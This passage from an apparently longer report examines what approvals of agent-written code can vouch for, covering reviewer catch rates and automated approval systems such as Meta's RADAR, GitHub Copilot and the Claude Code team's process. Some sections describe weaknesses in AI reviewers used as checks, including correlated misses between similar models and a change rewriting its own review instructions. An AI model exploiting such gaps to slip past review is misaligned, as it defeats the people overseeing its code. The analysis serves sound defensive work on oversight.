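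Martin has since changed his approach, at least partly. Mark Seemann, a programmer who writes about software design, noted on 12 October that Martin had recently "walked back on his harness use", meaning the tests and other constraints around an agent. Seemann doesn't say that Martin has gone back to reading code, but Martin's confidence in unread code rested on those constraints, so the July post no longer describes a settled method.

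In *Releasing AI-generated software*, Seemann (2026) focuses on whether releasing code that no one has read could work. He first asked how anyone could know that such code was correct, then reasoned that reading had never settled this either. Careful reviewers miss defects, and programmers who write tests first still forget some of the tests they need. Seemann was earlier sceptical of using agents to test other agents' work, but now sees no inherent barrier to software that agents write and check themselves. He argues that this process would only have to be better than the human one, an argument also made about self-driving cars. He doesn't claim that agents have reached that point.

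This is a fair standard for deciding whether to release software, but good results don't show that an approver read or understood the code.

The more practical objection is that agents may write too much code for approvers to understand. *Harness Engineering* describes an OpenAI team that typed no code by hand and had a product of over a million lines after five months. That is roughly 9,000 lines per working day, not counting code the agents later replaced. According to Fowler's *Fragments* (2026), participants in a July 2026 retreat on the future of software development concluded that verifying code, rather than writing it, was now the bottleneck. In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey 2027*, 76% of developers said they couldn't verify AI-written code fast enough, though Sonar sells code verification tools. In January, Osmani told developers never to commit code they couldn't explain,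 but by August, in *Agentic Code Quality* (2026), he thought agents wrote too much code for anyone to read, and he was deliberately choosing where to rely on constraints instead of reading.

Some engineers worked without routine code review long before coding agents existed. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes a hardware team of about 20 designers and 20 test engineers who didn't review code by default. As of 2013, about 1,000 machines generated and ran tests for them around the clock. The team is a good precedent for merging code that no second person has read, but a weaker one for merging code that nobody understands, because people on the team had designed the logic.

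Martin's constraints might have helped with the payment retry. A mutation testing tool could have shown that no test depended on the idempotency key, by replacing the key with a blank and finding that every test still passed. But somebody would then have to decide what the missing test should check. An agent that had misunderstood the key might add a test to confirm that every attempt gets a new key, and that test would fail if someone later fixed the double charge.

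### Is a coding agent like a compiler?

Programmers rely on a lot of code they have never read. Hardly anyone inspects the machine instructions that a compiler produces from their code, for example. Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026) quotes Martin as saying that he doesn't review an agent's code for the same reason he doesn't review a compiler's output, and that he has learned to trust "a properly constrained AI" within limits.

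A compiler is repeatable, like the fixed code generators whose output reviewers can reasonably skim, so years of good results are strong evidence that the next one will be good. An agent's past results are much weaker evidence because its output varies. Johnson (2026) sums this up in *Harness Engineering* as "Same prompt, two runs, two outputs". Repeatability may matter less than it sounds, since the team merges only one output, and that code stays the same until someone edits it. But the team can't delete the code and expect the same prompt to reproduce it.

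The lack of a full specification is a bigger problem for the analogy. A programming language has rules that determine what each line means, and a compiler that breaks them has a bug. The developer who asked for the payment retry said only that failed payments should be retried, without mentioning idempotency keys. The agent had to decide how to use them, and nothing she had written made its choice wrong. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) makes the related point that language models don't know the developer's context.

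A developer can close some of that gap by writing more down. Bouchery (2026), in *I No Longer Read My Agents' Code*, compares an agent to a competent subcontractor who doesn't know the business and guesses wherever the specification leaves something out. Bouchery has the agent derive test cases from a detailed specification before it writes any code, then turn them into a script that can check the application without a language model. Bouchery says the script's result is "only as good as the test". Bouchery also keeps the code readable in case someone needs to read it, whereas people don't usually expect a compiler's output to be readable.

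If the specification states everything that matters and the tests check it, an agent starts to resemble a compiler, and a person can reasonably review the specification instead of the code. The reviewer still has to understand the specification, including how the system should behave when things go wrong. That may be easier than understanding the code, but isn't always. *Fragments* (2026) records the suggestion that programming languages survived attempts to replace them because they suit how people understand computation. A specification precise enough to rule out the double charge might be almost as hard to review as the 240 lines.

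The comparison with libraries, which are packages of ready-made code, has a similar weakness. Developers rarely read a popular library's code, but thousands of other projects run it and report its faults, and its maintainers usually know how it works. Only the shop uses its payment retry code, and that code has no such history. If the agent had called an established payment library that handled the keys itself, the developer would have had a better reason not to read that part.

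### What reviewers say they understand

The survey behind Kerner's figure on review standards also covered how well people understand AI-generated code. LeadDev, which publishes material for engineering leaders, ran it in the United States and Europe. CodeRabbit, which sells an automated reviewer, sponsored it. Of the 377 respondents, 325 finished the questionnaire.

Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Many of the other 74% may have been fairly confident, and nobody tested their understanding. 58% said they understood the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Yet 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Many of these reviewers therefore seem to understand what a change is for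 and some of how it works, which would not have been enough to catch the double charge.

CodeRabbit's sponsorship is a reason for caution, but these answers are hard to dismiss entirely because they include admissions about the respondents' own work. An earlier LeadDev report found that 57% of organisations required people to review all AI-generated code, but these answers suggest that such a rule won't by itself make reviewers understand the code.

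### Asking for less than full understanding

One compromise is to require more understanding where a fault would do more damage. In his January article, Osmani asks for a human security review of anything that touches payments, logins, secrets or untrusted input. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, would send any change to payment logic or shared interfaces to an engineer who owns that area, whoever wrote the change. Most low-risk changes at CodeRabbit merge without human review.

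Under either rule, a person would have examined the payment retry. But somebody has to judge the risk first, and 68% of the LeadDev respondents said reviewers didn't consistently know which changes needed closer attention. A team can automate part of this judgment by listing sensitive folders such as payments/. However, if the agent had put all the retry code in shared/http/, a check based on that list might have classed it as routine network code.

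Another compromise is to understand the design but not the individual lines. Hughes once had to review an overhaul of more than a hundred files and asked the author to explain it in person instead of reading it all. Hughes disagreed with some of the choices but could tell that the author had thought them through. A conversation like this is a good way to expose a bad plan, but the plan for the payment retry was fine and the fault was in one line. Hughes suggests asking authors, "What happens if this call fails?" The directing developer would probably have answered, correctly, that the code tries again. To find the fault, a reviewer needed to ask what happens if the call succeeds and the shop never finds out.

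A team could instead require that at least one person, either the author or an approver, can explain the change. Hughes would give this duty to the author, since reviewers waste time guessing from the code whether the author understood it. This takes less work than requiring everyone to understand everything, and the developer who directed the agent already knows what she asked for. A written explanation is weak evidence of understanding, because an agent can produce one in seconds. Answers to live questions are harder to fake, and Bodkin and colleagues have proposed formal comprehension audits that work similarly. The questioner must still know the subject well enough to recognise a poor answer.

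If a change is easy to revert and its faults would do little harm, it seems reasonable for the approver to know only its purpose and rely on tests for the rest. For code that charges customers, at least one person should be able to explain before the merge how it fails, though that person doesn't have to be the approver. If the developer who directed the agent had worked through what happens when a confirmation is lost, the payments lead could have questioned her for ten minutes and approved the retry without tracing the code. That approval would mean that the lead trusted the developer's explanation, so anyone who later wanted to know how the code works should ask the developer rather than the lead.

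## What can an approver vouch for about correctness?

How much a reader should rely on an approval depends on how many faulty changes the approver would also have approved.

### How much an approval should raise confidence

Suppose agents write 1,000 changes and 100 of them contain a serious defect. A reviewer catches half of the defective changes and never rejects a sound one. She approves 950 changes, 50 of them defective, so an approved change has a 5.3% chance of containing a serious defect, down from 10% before her review.

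More generally, let p be the chance that a change has a serious defect and c the share of such defects that the reviewer catches. If she never rejects a sound change, the chance of a defect after her approval is:

p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

The numerator is the share of all changes that are defective and that she approves, and the denominator is the share of all changes she approves. The table uses p = 10%. All the inputs are illustrative.

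| Reviewers | Defects caught | Chance of a defect after approval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10% |
| One weak reviewer | 10% | 9.1% |
| One better reviewer | 50% | 5.3% |
| Two better reviewers, independent misses | 75% between them | 2.7% |
| Two better reviewers, same misses | 50% between them | 5.3% |

A reader learns almost nothing from the weak reviewer's approval. A second good reviewer may roughly halve the remaining risk if the two reviewers' misses are independent, or add nothing if they miss the same defects. The history shows two approvals in both cases. If neither approver of the payment retry knew what an idempotency key was for, both would have missed the double charge, and so would a third colleague with the same gap.

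Real reviewers also reject some sound changes. If the better reviewer rejected a tenth of them, the chance of a defect after her approval would rise from 5.3% to 5.8%, because she would approve fewer sound changes. The bigger problem is the time authors spend reworking code that was fine.

### How many defects do reviewers catch?

Review comments can't show what c is, because nobody knows how many defects the reviewers missed. To measure c, researchers have to give reviewers code whose defects the researchers already know.

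For *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed code revision. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which 11 practitioners and students found more bugs when they used software that analyses what else a change affects. So c depends on the code and the reviewer's tools as well as on the reviewer, and a team can't assume that someone who catches most defects in short, simple changes will do as well on a complicated one.

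Many recent experiments have tested automated reviewers, which are cheap to run hundreds of times. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models review 90 agent-written changes to Django, a Python web framework. All 90 changes had passed the original tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because those changes failed a stronger set of tests. Each model reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering.

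The weakest setting rejected 12 of the 55 wrong changes and the best rejected 30, so c is between 22% and 55%. The best setting, the Opus model at high effort, also rejected 2 of the 35 correct changes. If one incoming change in six is wrong, as the stronger tests suggest for Django, approval from this reviewer lowers the chance that a change is wrong from 16.7% to 8.8%. Shen and colleagues conclude that no setting is a strong gate. Two of the three work at Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that uses AI review in this way, so they had little reason to understate the results.

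Some of the "wrong" changes may have been acceptable. The researchers used a model to classify the 55 changes, and it labeled 32 as cases where the original bug report didn't require what the failing test checked. It labeled only six as cases where the report clearly did. Opus at high effort caught five of those six, but six cases are too few to give a reliable rate. Of the reviewers' 290 approvals of wrong changes, 111 came with feedback that described the defect the stronger test was checking for, which anyone who saw only the verdict would have missed.

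Automated reviewers did much better in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026). Its developers planted 65 defects in scientific code, and their automatic checks and AI reviewer together stopped 64. The models they compared caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached the review stage. The model they chose caught the most, but it also rejected 40 of 69 sound changes, more than any other model. Its approval is good evidence that a change has none of these defects, but a team using it would have to deal with many false rejections.

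The gap between the two experiments may come from differences in the defects as much as in the reviewers. Agents had made the Django mistakes themselves, and those mistakes had already passed a set of tests. A deliberately planted defect may be easier to find.

### Do two reviewers miss the same things?

In the Django results, two reviewers tended to miss the same wrong changes. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the 55 wrong changes, and the smaller Haiku model at high effort rejected 27. Both rejected 22 of the same changes, so both missed 21. If their misses had been independent, they would both have missed only about 13.

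With p = 10%, and ignoring the few sound changes the reviewers rejected, approval from Opus alone would leave a 5.0% chance of a defect. Adding Haiku's approval would lower it to 4.1%. If Haiku had the same catch rate but its misses were independent of Opus's, the chance would fall to 2.6%. Some wrong changes were hard for every reviewer. Shen and colleagues found that the change under review explained far more of the variation in catches than the model or its effort setting did.

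Both models come from the same company and may have similar gaps, but using models from different companies doesn't always fix this. The experiments in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) used small Python functions that were wrong only by the conventions of a particular field, such as insurance or aviation maintenance. Even in a panel of four models from three families, detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the bug and the model. A reviewer could spot one bug, a flat tax rate where the law sets brackets, from the arithmetic alone. Another function used the wrong kind of interpolation to estimate interest rates between two dates. All five AI reviews of it raised a point about sorting instead and passed the code as correct.

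Five matching verdicts were no better evidence than one there, because all five reviews lacked the same piece of knowledge. The double charge is a similar bug, since the code looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't know how payment services use the key. A second approver from the payments team would probably have helped more than another strong programmer who had never handled payments.

Experiments with only a handful of cases can't establish exact rates. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) compared four ways of running AI review on eight cases, and an apparent result disappeared after statistical correction. Even five wins and no losses would not have reached the usual threshold for significance.

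### What misleads reviewers of agent-written changes?

Reviewers say they are warier of code written by agents. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written changes. Each answered matching questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI.

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
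|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approves mainly after reasoning through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Blocks a change if part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |

Overall, 61% said they required more evidence for AI-written changes. They reported using different kinds of checks, but not more kinds. For difficult logic, 53% would sometimes trust a human author's reasoning, while only 15% would trust AI output because it passed its tests. With AI-written changes, they were more likely to run the tests themselves or rewrite part of the code to see whether it came out the same.

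These are reports of what people think they do. The question about human-written changes always came first, on the same page, which may have encouraged people to answer the second more strictly. Singh and colleagues labelled revisions as written by a person or by AI, and found no statistically supported effect on what participants accepted. Both results can be right, because the experiment tested a label on one small revision, while the survey was about whole changes, where reviewers may also know the author. But a reviewer's belief that she is stricter with agents isn't good evidence that her c is higher.

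A reviewer's own reasoning is also limited to the cases she thought of, even if she says she has reasoned through every critical one. Among the 158 respondents who found AI-written changes harder to approve, the most common explanation was missing project context (41%), ahead of code that looked plausible but was wrong (29%). Reviewers supply some of that context. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which most human interventions on agents' pull requests were guidance, including explanations of a project's conventions.

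Duplicated code is easy to miss because a review tool shows the edited lines and not the existing function the author could have used. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for duplication in 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source Python project. They used a model to compare the meaning of each new function with that of every function already in the project, then scored each pull request by its closest match, with a higher score meaning more similar code. Agents' pull requests averaged 0.29 and people's averaged 0.15.

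Huang and colleagues also used software to classify the emotions in reviewers' comments from a wider set of Python projects. Comments on agents' changes were more often neutral or joyful, and less often angry or disgusted. The researchers think that plausible-looking code hides the duplication from reviewers. They may be right, but a comment's tone is poor evidence of what the reviewer noticed. Reviewers may see no point in getting angry at an agent, and the software may misclassify technical comments because it was trained on general English.

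The finding about duplication is better supported, though it comes from one project and older agents. In a newer benchmark, from *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), agents worked through a series of tasks in the same codebase. They nearly always looked at the relevant code they had written earlier, but their reuse of it fell from 84% to 69% over the series.

An approver can be right that duplicated code is correct when it is merged, but the duplication can cause trouble later. If the shop had two copies of its retry code, an engineer could fix the double charge in one and leave customers paying twice through the other.

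### What tests and staged release can support

Many changes that pass their tests may still be wrong. Shen and colleagues found that the stronger tests rejected 18.6% of 14,446 agent-written changes that had passed the original benchmark tests. Some of those rejections were probably too strict, for the same reason as in Shen and colleagues' own sample.

Tests are weaker evidence when the agent that wrote the code also wrote them, because it is likely to make the same mistakes in both. Suppose the agent in the payment example also wrote the stand-in for the payment service. If it assumed that a dropped connection meant the card hadn't been charged, it would have built that error into both the code and the stand-in, and the tests would pass. Before opening the agent's tests, an approver can list the cases that matter to her, then check which are missing. She can also check that a new test fails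 on the old code, since a test that passes with or without the change is little evidence that the change works. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) proposes that review tools separate an agent's claims about its work from the results of the checks, and plans experiments to find out whether this improves review.

Static analysis examines code without running it. It is good at finding known patterns, such as a file that the program never closes or a password written into the source. It can cover every line, including ones no test reaches, but it only finds what somebody has written a rule for. Generating a new key for each payment attempt is valid code, so a general-purpose tool would have no rule to flag it.

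In a staged release, a team gives the change to a small share of customers first and watches the results before extending it to everyone. This tests the code against the real payment service, but rare faults take time to appear. Suppose the shop handles 20,000 payments a day, sends 1% of them through the new code, and loses the confirmation in one payment out of 2,000. The chance of at least one double charge is about 10% on the first day and 50% after a week. The shop might not notice it, because its software would record a failed attempt followed by a successful one. A staged release would mainly have limited the number of customers who paid twice. It also starts after the merge, so the approver can make it a condition of her approval but can't yet vouch for its result.

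### What a proof covers

A machine-checked proof can cover every possible input, not just a selection of them. Someone states a property of the program in a formal language, a person or an AI model writes a proof, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. It doesn't matter if the AI writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof.

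Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company, working with another company, Theorem, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that searches for bugs by running software on huge numbers of generated inputs. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the team turned the project's existing tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that the programs would not crash on any input up to 64 MB. The work uncovered hundreds of bugs that the earlier testing had missed.

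A proof like this is much better evidence than a reviewer's opinion for the property it states, but that property is narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 entry points into the libraries, and only in a model of one kind of processor running Linux. They show that the programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A library could meet that standard and still return the wrong answer every time. The payment retry code might meet it too, since it charges customers twice without crashing.

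A proof catches all defects of one kind and none of the others. If a fifth of serious defects were crashes, a proof that a change can't crash would give an overall c of 20% in the formula and lower the chance of a defect from 10% to 8.2%.

Proofs can cover broader properties when there is a precise standard to prove them against. The same project proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to its published format. The shop has no such document for its payments. Somebody would have to write down that all attempts at the same payment must use the same key, and describe how the payment service behaves. If that description wrongly said that a lost connection always means no charge, the checker could accept a proof that customers never pay twice, even though some still would. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that a proof covers only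 its own model and specification, and that choosing these well is now the bottleneck. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but the limit on what a proof covers follows from how proofs work.

### What an approver can truthfully say

An approver rarely knows p or c for a particular change, so she usually can't say how likely it is to be correct. She can be sure of what she checked, but to call the change correct she would have to guess about everything she didn't check. Linux reviewers already do something similar, since their Reviewed-by tag disclaims any guarantee that the patch will work.

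For the payment retry, the payments lead might have written: "I read the changes in payments/ and ran the tests. I checked that we stop after three attempts. I didn't check what happens if a charge succeeds and we lose the confirmation." This would still have been true after the first double charge. Two approvers who each write "this is correct" may have checked exactly the same lines, but with this note the second approver would have known where to look, making it less likely that both would miss the same thing.

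This kind of statement is limited because people can only list the gaps they know about. If the lead had never thought about lost confirmations, she couldn't have said that she hadn't checked for them. But a colleague who knew payments could have read her short list and noticed that lost confirmations were missing from it.

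## Can an automated reviewer approve a change?

Some automated reviewers only comment on a change, and people decide what to do about the comments. Others can also block it from merging until someone deals with the findings. A few can approve it, and theirs may be the only approval required.

Teams have let software block merges for years, often through a failed test. Letting it approve them is a bigger step because wrong approvals are harder to catch. The author will notice and complain if an automated reviewer blocks a sound change, but if it approves a faulty one, the problem may go unnoticed until a customer runs into it.

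### What GitHub counts

By default, GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, leaves a "Comment" review, which doesn't count towards a repository's required approvals. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let it approve changes too, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). If a repository requires only one approval, Copilot's can then be enough. The feature is in public preview. New commits cancel Copilot's approval, and administrators can choose which file paths it may approve. The online shop could let it approve changes to help pages but not to `payments/`.

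Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve. A favourable assessment alone doesn't count towards the approval requirement.

Software could supply a required approval on GitHub well before this. A developer could avoid a colleague's review by using GitHub Actions, a service that runs scripts automatically, to approve her change. In January 2022, GitHub added a setting that let administrators prevent this, but these approvals still counted by default so that existing workflows wouldn't break (GitHub, 2022).

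A rule that requires two approvals therefore doesn't guarantee that any person approved. Anthropic advises its customers to require approval from code owners instead, to give every file an owner, and to make sure the owners are people. It also tells them to keep the owners' credentials away from agents.

Copilot reads its review instructions from the branch that contains the proposed change. This lets developers try out new instructions before merging them, but it also lets a change alter the instructions for its own review. Administrators who turn on approvals would be wise to leave the instruction files off the list of paths Copilot may approve.

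Copilot can also review changes from its own coding agent, and in August GitHub (2026) extended this to automatic reviews. According to GitHub's documentation, when a developer asks that agent for a change, her own approval doesn't count towards the requirement. So it seems that one Copilot product could write a change and another could supply the only approval it needs.

### How Meta's RADAR decides

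*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that can approve and merge changes without a person. Meta built it because reviewers were falling behind. In a year, changes per developer rose by 51% and code per change more than doubled, while the share of changes that people reviewed within 24 hours fell.

RADAR first sorts changes by who or what wrote them. Some come from codemods, scripts that make the same kind of edit in many places. If a codemod involves no AI and Meta has already vetted it, its changes need no separate AI review. If a codemod uses an AI model to generate its edits, RADAR examines each change, because the output can vary. It also examines each change from RACER, Meta's coding agent for routine jobs such as removing unused code. RACER works from "runbooks", stored prompts that each describe one kind of job. Changes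 that people submit take a separate path, even if an AI helped to write them.

RADAR then applies eligibility rules. A runbook qualifies only if it has caused no production incidents in the previous 60 days and people have rarely rejected or reverted its changes. RADAR also limits how many changes a runbook can merge in a day. A person who submits a change needs an eligible role and an on-call rota for the work. Human reviewers handle open-source code and anything that requires additional reviews.

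A machine-learning model then scores each change on how likely it is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. Parts of the company can set their own thresholds, but by default a person's change qualifies only if it is among the safest 5%. For most AI bots the figure is 20%, and for runbooks with a strong record it is 50%. A more lenient threshold makes sense for a runbook because it does one narrow job repeatedly and has a record at it, so its next change is more predictable than a person's.

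An AI reviewer then checks whether each edit in the code is of a safe kind, such as extra logging or new tests, and looks for signs of risk, such as logic errors and security holes. RADAR accepts the change only if every edit is of a safe kind and the reviewer finds no sign of risk and rates its confidence at 8 or more out of 10. That score is the model's rating of its own judgment, so an 8 doesn't mean that the code has an 80% chance of being right. Adams and colleagues don't report how often changes with that score turn out to be faulty.

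Finally, RADAR runs deterministic checks, which give the same result every time they run on the same code. A change that fails at any stage goes to a human reviewer.

The payment retry would probably have gone to a human reviewer too. RADAR's AI reviewer should turn away changes to business logic that need human judgment, and 240 lines of new payment code look like a clear case. The human reviewer could still have missed the double charge.

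### Deferred review and waived review

When a person submits a change, RADAR can give two levels of permission. "RADAR Verification" lets the author merge immediately, but a colleague must still review the change afterwards. RADAR then applies stricter criteria, and a change that meets them receives "RADAR Approval", which waives the later review. The author can always choose to wait for a human reviewer instead. Bots' changes can't be merged first and reviewed later. Once RADAR approves one, it merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

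A deferred review can find the same faults as an ordinary one, but only after they have done damage. The shop takes 20,000 payments a day and loses one confirmation in 2,000, so the retry code would double-charge about ten customers a day. A colleague who found the fault three days after a full release would have about 30 customers to refund. She might also review the code less carefully because it already seems to be running well.

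In *10x Faster Change Management. Compliance Included*, an engineer at the company Mirage explains that an AI reviewer's approval is enough to merge a change unless it touches high-risk files, such as those for authentication and database migrations. Changes to those files still need approval from someone other than the author. Each week, a person goes through all the merges that relied on the AI's approval. The script that decides which files are high-risk is itself on the high-risk list, so nobody can loosen the rules without another person's approval.

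Whatever its risk score, RADAR excludes code subject to the financial-reporting controls that public companies maintain under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law from 2002. Adams and colleagues say the constraints on such code require human judgment. At Meta, a person has to review even a corrected label in an accounting report, though the change may be as safe as the same correction elsewhere. The shop's payment code might fall under a similar rule if the shop were a public company and the code fed its sales figures.

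### Do RADAR's results show that automated review works?

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 when Adams and colleagues wrote their paper. The merged changes had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the rate of production incidents.

These are good results, but they reflect the whole system, including its choice of which changes to handle, so they don't measure the effect of replacing a human reviewer with an automated one. RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to go wrong, and those would have had fewer reverts and incidents no matter who reviewed them.

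The risk score could produce a large gap by itself. In an example that Adams and colleagues give, the score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes must then contain the remaining 40%. The flagged changes would cause incidents 13.5 times as often as the rest:

(0.60 / 0.10) / (0.40 / 0.90) = 13.5

RADAR is usually more selective than this. In most cases it accepts at most the safest half of changes, and it also bars runbooks that recently caused an incident. So it isn't surprising that the changes it handles rarely cause incidents.

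Meta could isolate the effect of automated review by randomly sending half of the changes that RADAR was ready to approve to human reviewers. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they had no random assignment. Their closest evidence is a footnote, which says that experts examined every incident and appears to mean that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This is reassuring, but the experts made that judgment after the fact.

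The rates may also look a little better than they should because they are calculated over all the changes RADAR reviewed, not just those it merged, and a change that never merges can't cause an incident. If none of the 203,570 changes RADAR didn't merge were merged later, the rates per merged change would be about 1.6 times as high, or just over a half and about one thirty-first of the rates for other changes. Some of them probably did merge after a person reviewed them, which would make the correction smaller.

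Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR reduced the median time from publishing a change to closing it by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, and they don't publish the two medians. They probably mean that changes with human review took over 330% longer. That is at least 4.3 times as long, so the reduction would be about 77%. If they mean 3.3 times as long, the reduction would be about 70%. The selection problem affects this comparison too, because simple changes tend to get through review quickly anyway.

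### How the Claude Code team decides who must approve

Anthropic's Claude Code team also sorts changes by risk. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the team's process for a product in which Claude wrote about 90% of the code. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the edits in a fresh session. Then several agents look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on whether each reported bug is real. A separate review covers security. Unresolved findings from either review block the merge.

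A classifier then decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that certain files always need a person's approval, including those for billing and the automatic updater. On the Claude Code team, an agent's approval never counts as a person's, so when the rules require two approvals, two people must approve. This seems clearer than GitHub's arrangement, in which Copilot's approval can replace a colleague's.

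The goal is for most changes to merge with at most one person involved, and that person can be the author. Some changes will therefore merge without anyone but the author looking at them.

From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The number of reverts may still have risen. For example, if merged changes went from 1,000 to 2,000 and the reverted share fell from 5% to 3%, reverts would have risen from 50 to 60.

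These figures cover all three tiers, so they don't show how the changes without human approval turned out. The drop might also come from better tests or better models, since nobody ran the old process alongside the new one. But the team is right to track reverts and incidents. Wang explains that if either rises, the team has only moved human time from reviewing to repairing.

All the automated reviewers in this process are Claude, and paddo warns that they may miss the same things. In paddo's own code, Claude's review missed a bug that counted a refund twice after a payment service timed out, but two models from other companies each caught it.

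### From a human call to a human policy

Anthropic used to describe approval as a human decision. In March 2026 it launched Code Review, a product that sends several agents to look for bugs in a customer's pull request and posts what they find. Anthropic's announcement, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), said, "It won't approve PRs — that's still a human call." Anthropic already used the system on nearly all its own changes, and the share that received substantive comments had risen from 16% to 54%.

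That sentence still describes Code Review, whose findings neither approve nor block a change unless the customer builds a check that uses them. But seven months later the Claude Code team was merging some changes without any human approval, and Anthropic has since begun offering customers a way to automate approval. According to *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026), Claude Ship, a set of agents that handle pull requests, launched in the week of 24 November. One of the agents, Claude Approvals, is in beta. Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, tells developers that they set the merge decision through the repository's protection rules and an optional policy file. People still make a decision, but it can now cover a whole class of changes.

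In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes how the company checks its automated approvals. New AI reviewers start in "shadow mode", where people must approve their comments, and the security team tries to slip malicious changes past them. Some entire codebases still require human approval. Clinton estimates that the current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents at claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. That is useful, because those bugs had got past whatever checks existed at the time, but about two thirds would have got past the new checks too.

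### A company that doesn't sell code review

Meta studied its own system, and Anthropic and GitHub sell automated reviewers. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, has less of a stake in the answer, although it uses Claude and wants to show that its approach works. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that over 19% of changes in its two main codebases merge with an AI's approval and no human reviewer. Separate agents check whether the change does what its description says, whether the logic is right, and whether it is safe. The system does not approve large changes, so authors have to break them up, and any engineer can ask for a human review.

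Intercom began with a pilot of just over 100 changes and had to revert none of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Intercom's revert rate for AI-written backend code is only 0.53%. At that rate, a batch of 100 changes would have about a 59% chance of containing no reverts, whoever approved them.

The company also contrasts that 0.53% with 5.39% for backend code that people wrote. But this compares who wrote the code rather than who approved it, and engineers may be keeping the harder work for themselves. Intercom's best evidence is probably that downtime from faulty changes fell by 35% while deployments doubled. But the company changed a lot about how it builds software in those nine months, and AI approval was only part of that.

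### Which of the four claims can software make?

The strongest case for automated approval is that an AI reviewer can read every line of a 900-line change without getting tired or bored. But automated reviewers don't always read everything. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) explains that Copilot's reviews list the files it skipped under "Files not reviewed", and RADAR can approve a codemod's changes without an AI reading each one.

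An AI reviewer can often explain what a change does and how it might fail, which is most of what the second claim requires of a person. Whether this is real understanding probably matters less to a team than whether anyone can use it later. A colleague who reviews a change remembers some of it, but when software does the review, the team learns only what someone reads in the output. The Atomic Object developer whose client made AI approval sufficient feared that the whole team would learn less. That team still notifies everyone of every change, and people always review changes to its data models and programming interfaces. The Claude Code team accepts the loss more readily and says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026).

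An automated approval can be good evidence that a change is correct, and a team can measure how good by testing the reviewer on known faults, which few human reviewers would agree to. But an approval may mean something weaker than "this change is correct". RADAR's approval means that a change is safe enough to merge without human review, and a change that adds a harmless log message with the wrong wording could meet that standard.

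Software can't accept ownership in the sense used here, because it can't promise to answer for the change later. The Claude Code team's rule is "you land it, you own it", and at Intercom the engineer who ships a change remains accountable for it.

An automated approval reliably shows that the change met conditions somebody set. How far a later reader should trust it depends on those conditions and on how people check the results.

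| Process | What can merge without a person's approval | What people do about those changes |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR Verification | The lowest-risk changes that people submit | Review each one after the merge |
| RADAR Approval | Verified changes that meet stricter criteria | No review required |
| RADAR, bots' changes | Changes from approved sources that pass every stage | May reject them during a delay before the merge |
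| Claude Code team | Changes in the lowest risk tier | The author and on-call engineers watch the release |
| Intercom | Small changes that pass the agents' review | The engineer who ships the change watches it in production |
| Mirage | Changes that touch no high-risk file | Review all of them every week |

### Who stands behind the policy?

Somebody decides which classes of changes can merge without a person's approval. On GitHub, an administrator of the repository, organisation or enterprise makes this decision. At Meta, each organisation within the company sets its own risk thresholds. The people who set these rules may never see the changes that merge under them, but they are vouching that seriously wrong changes will be rare enough for the time saved to outweigh the harm.

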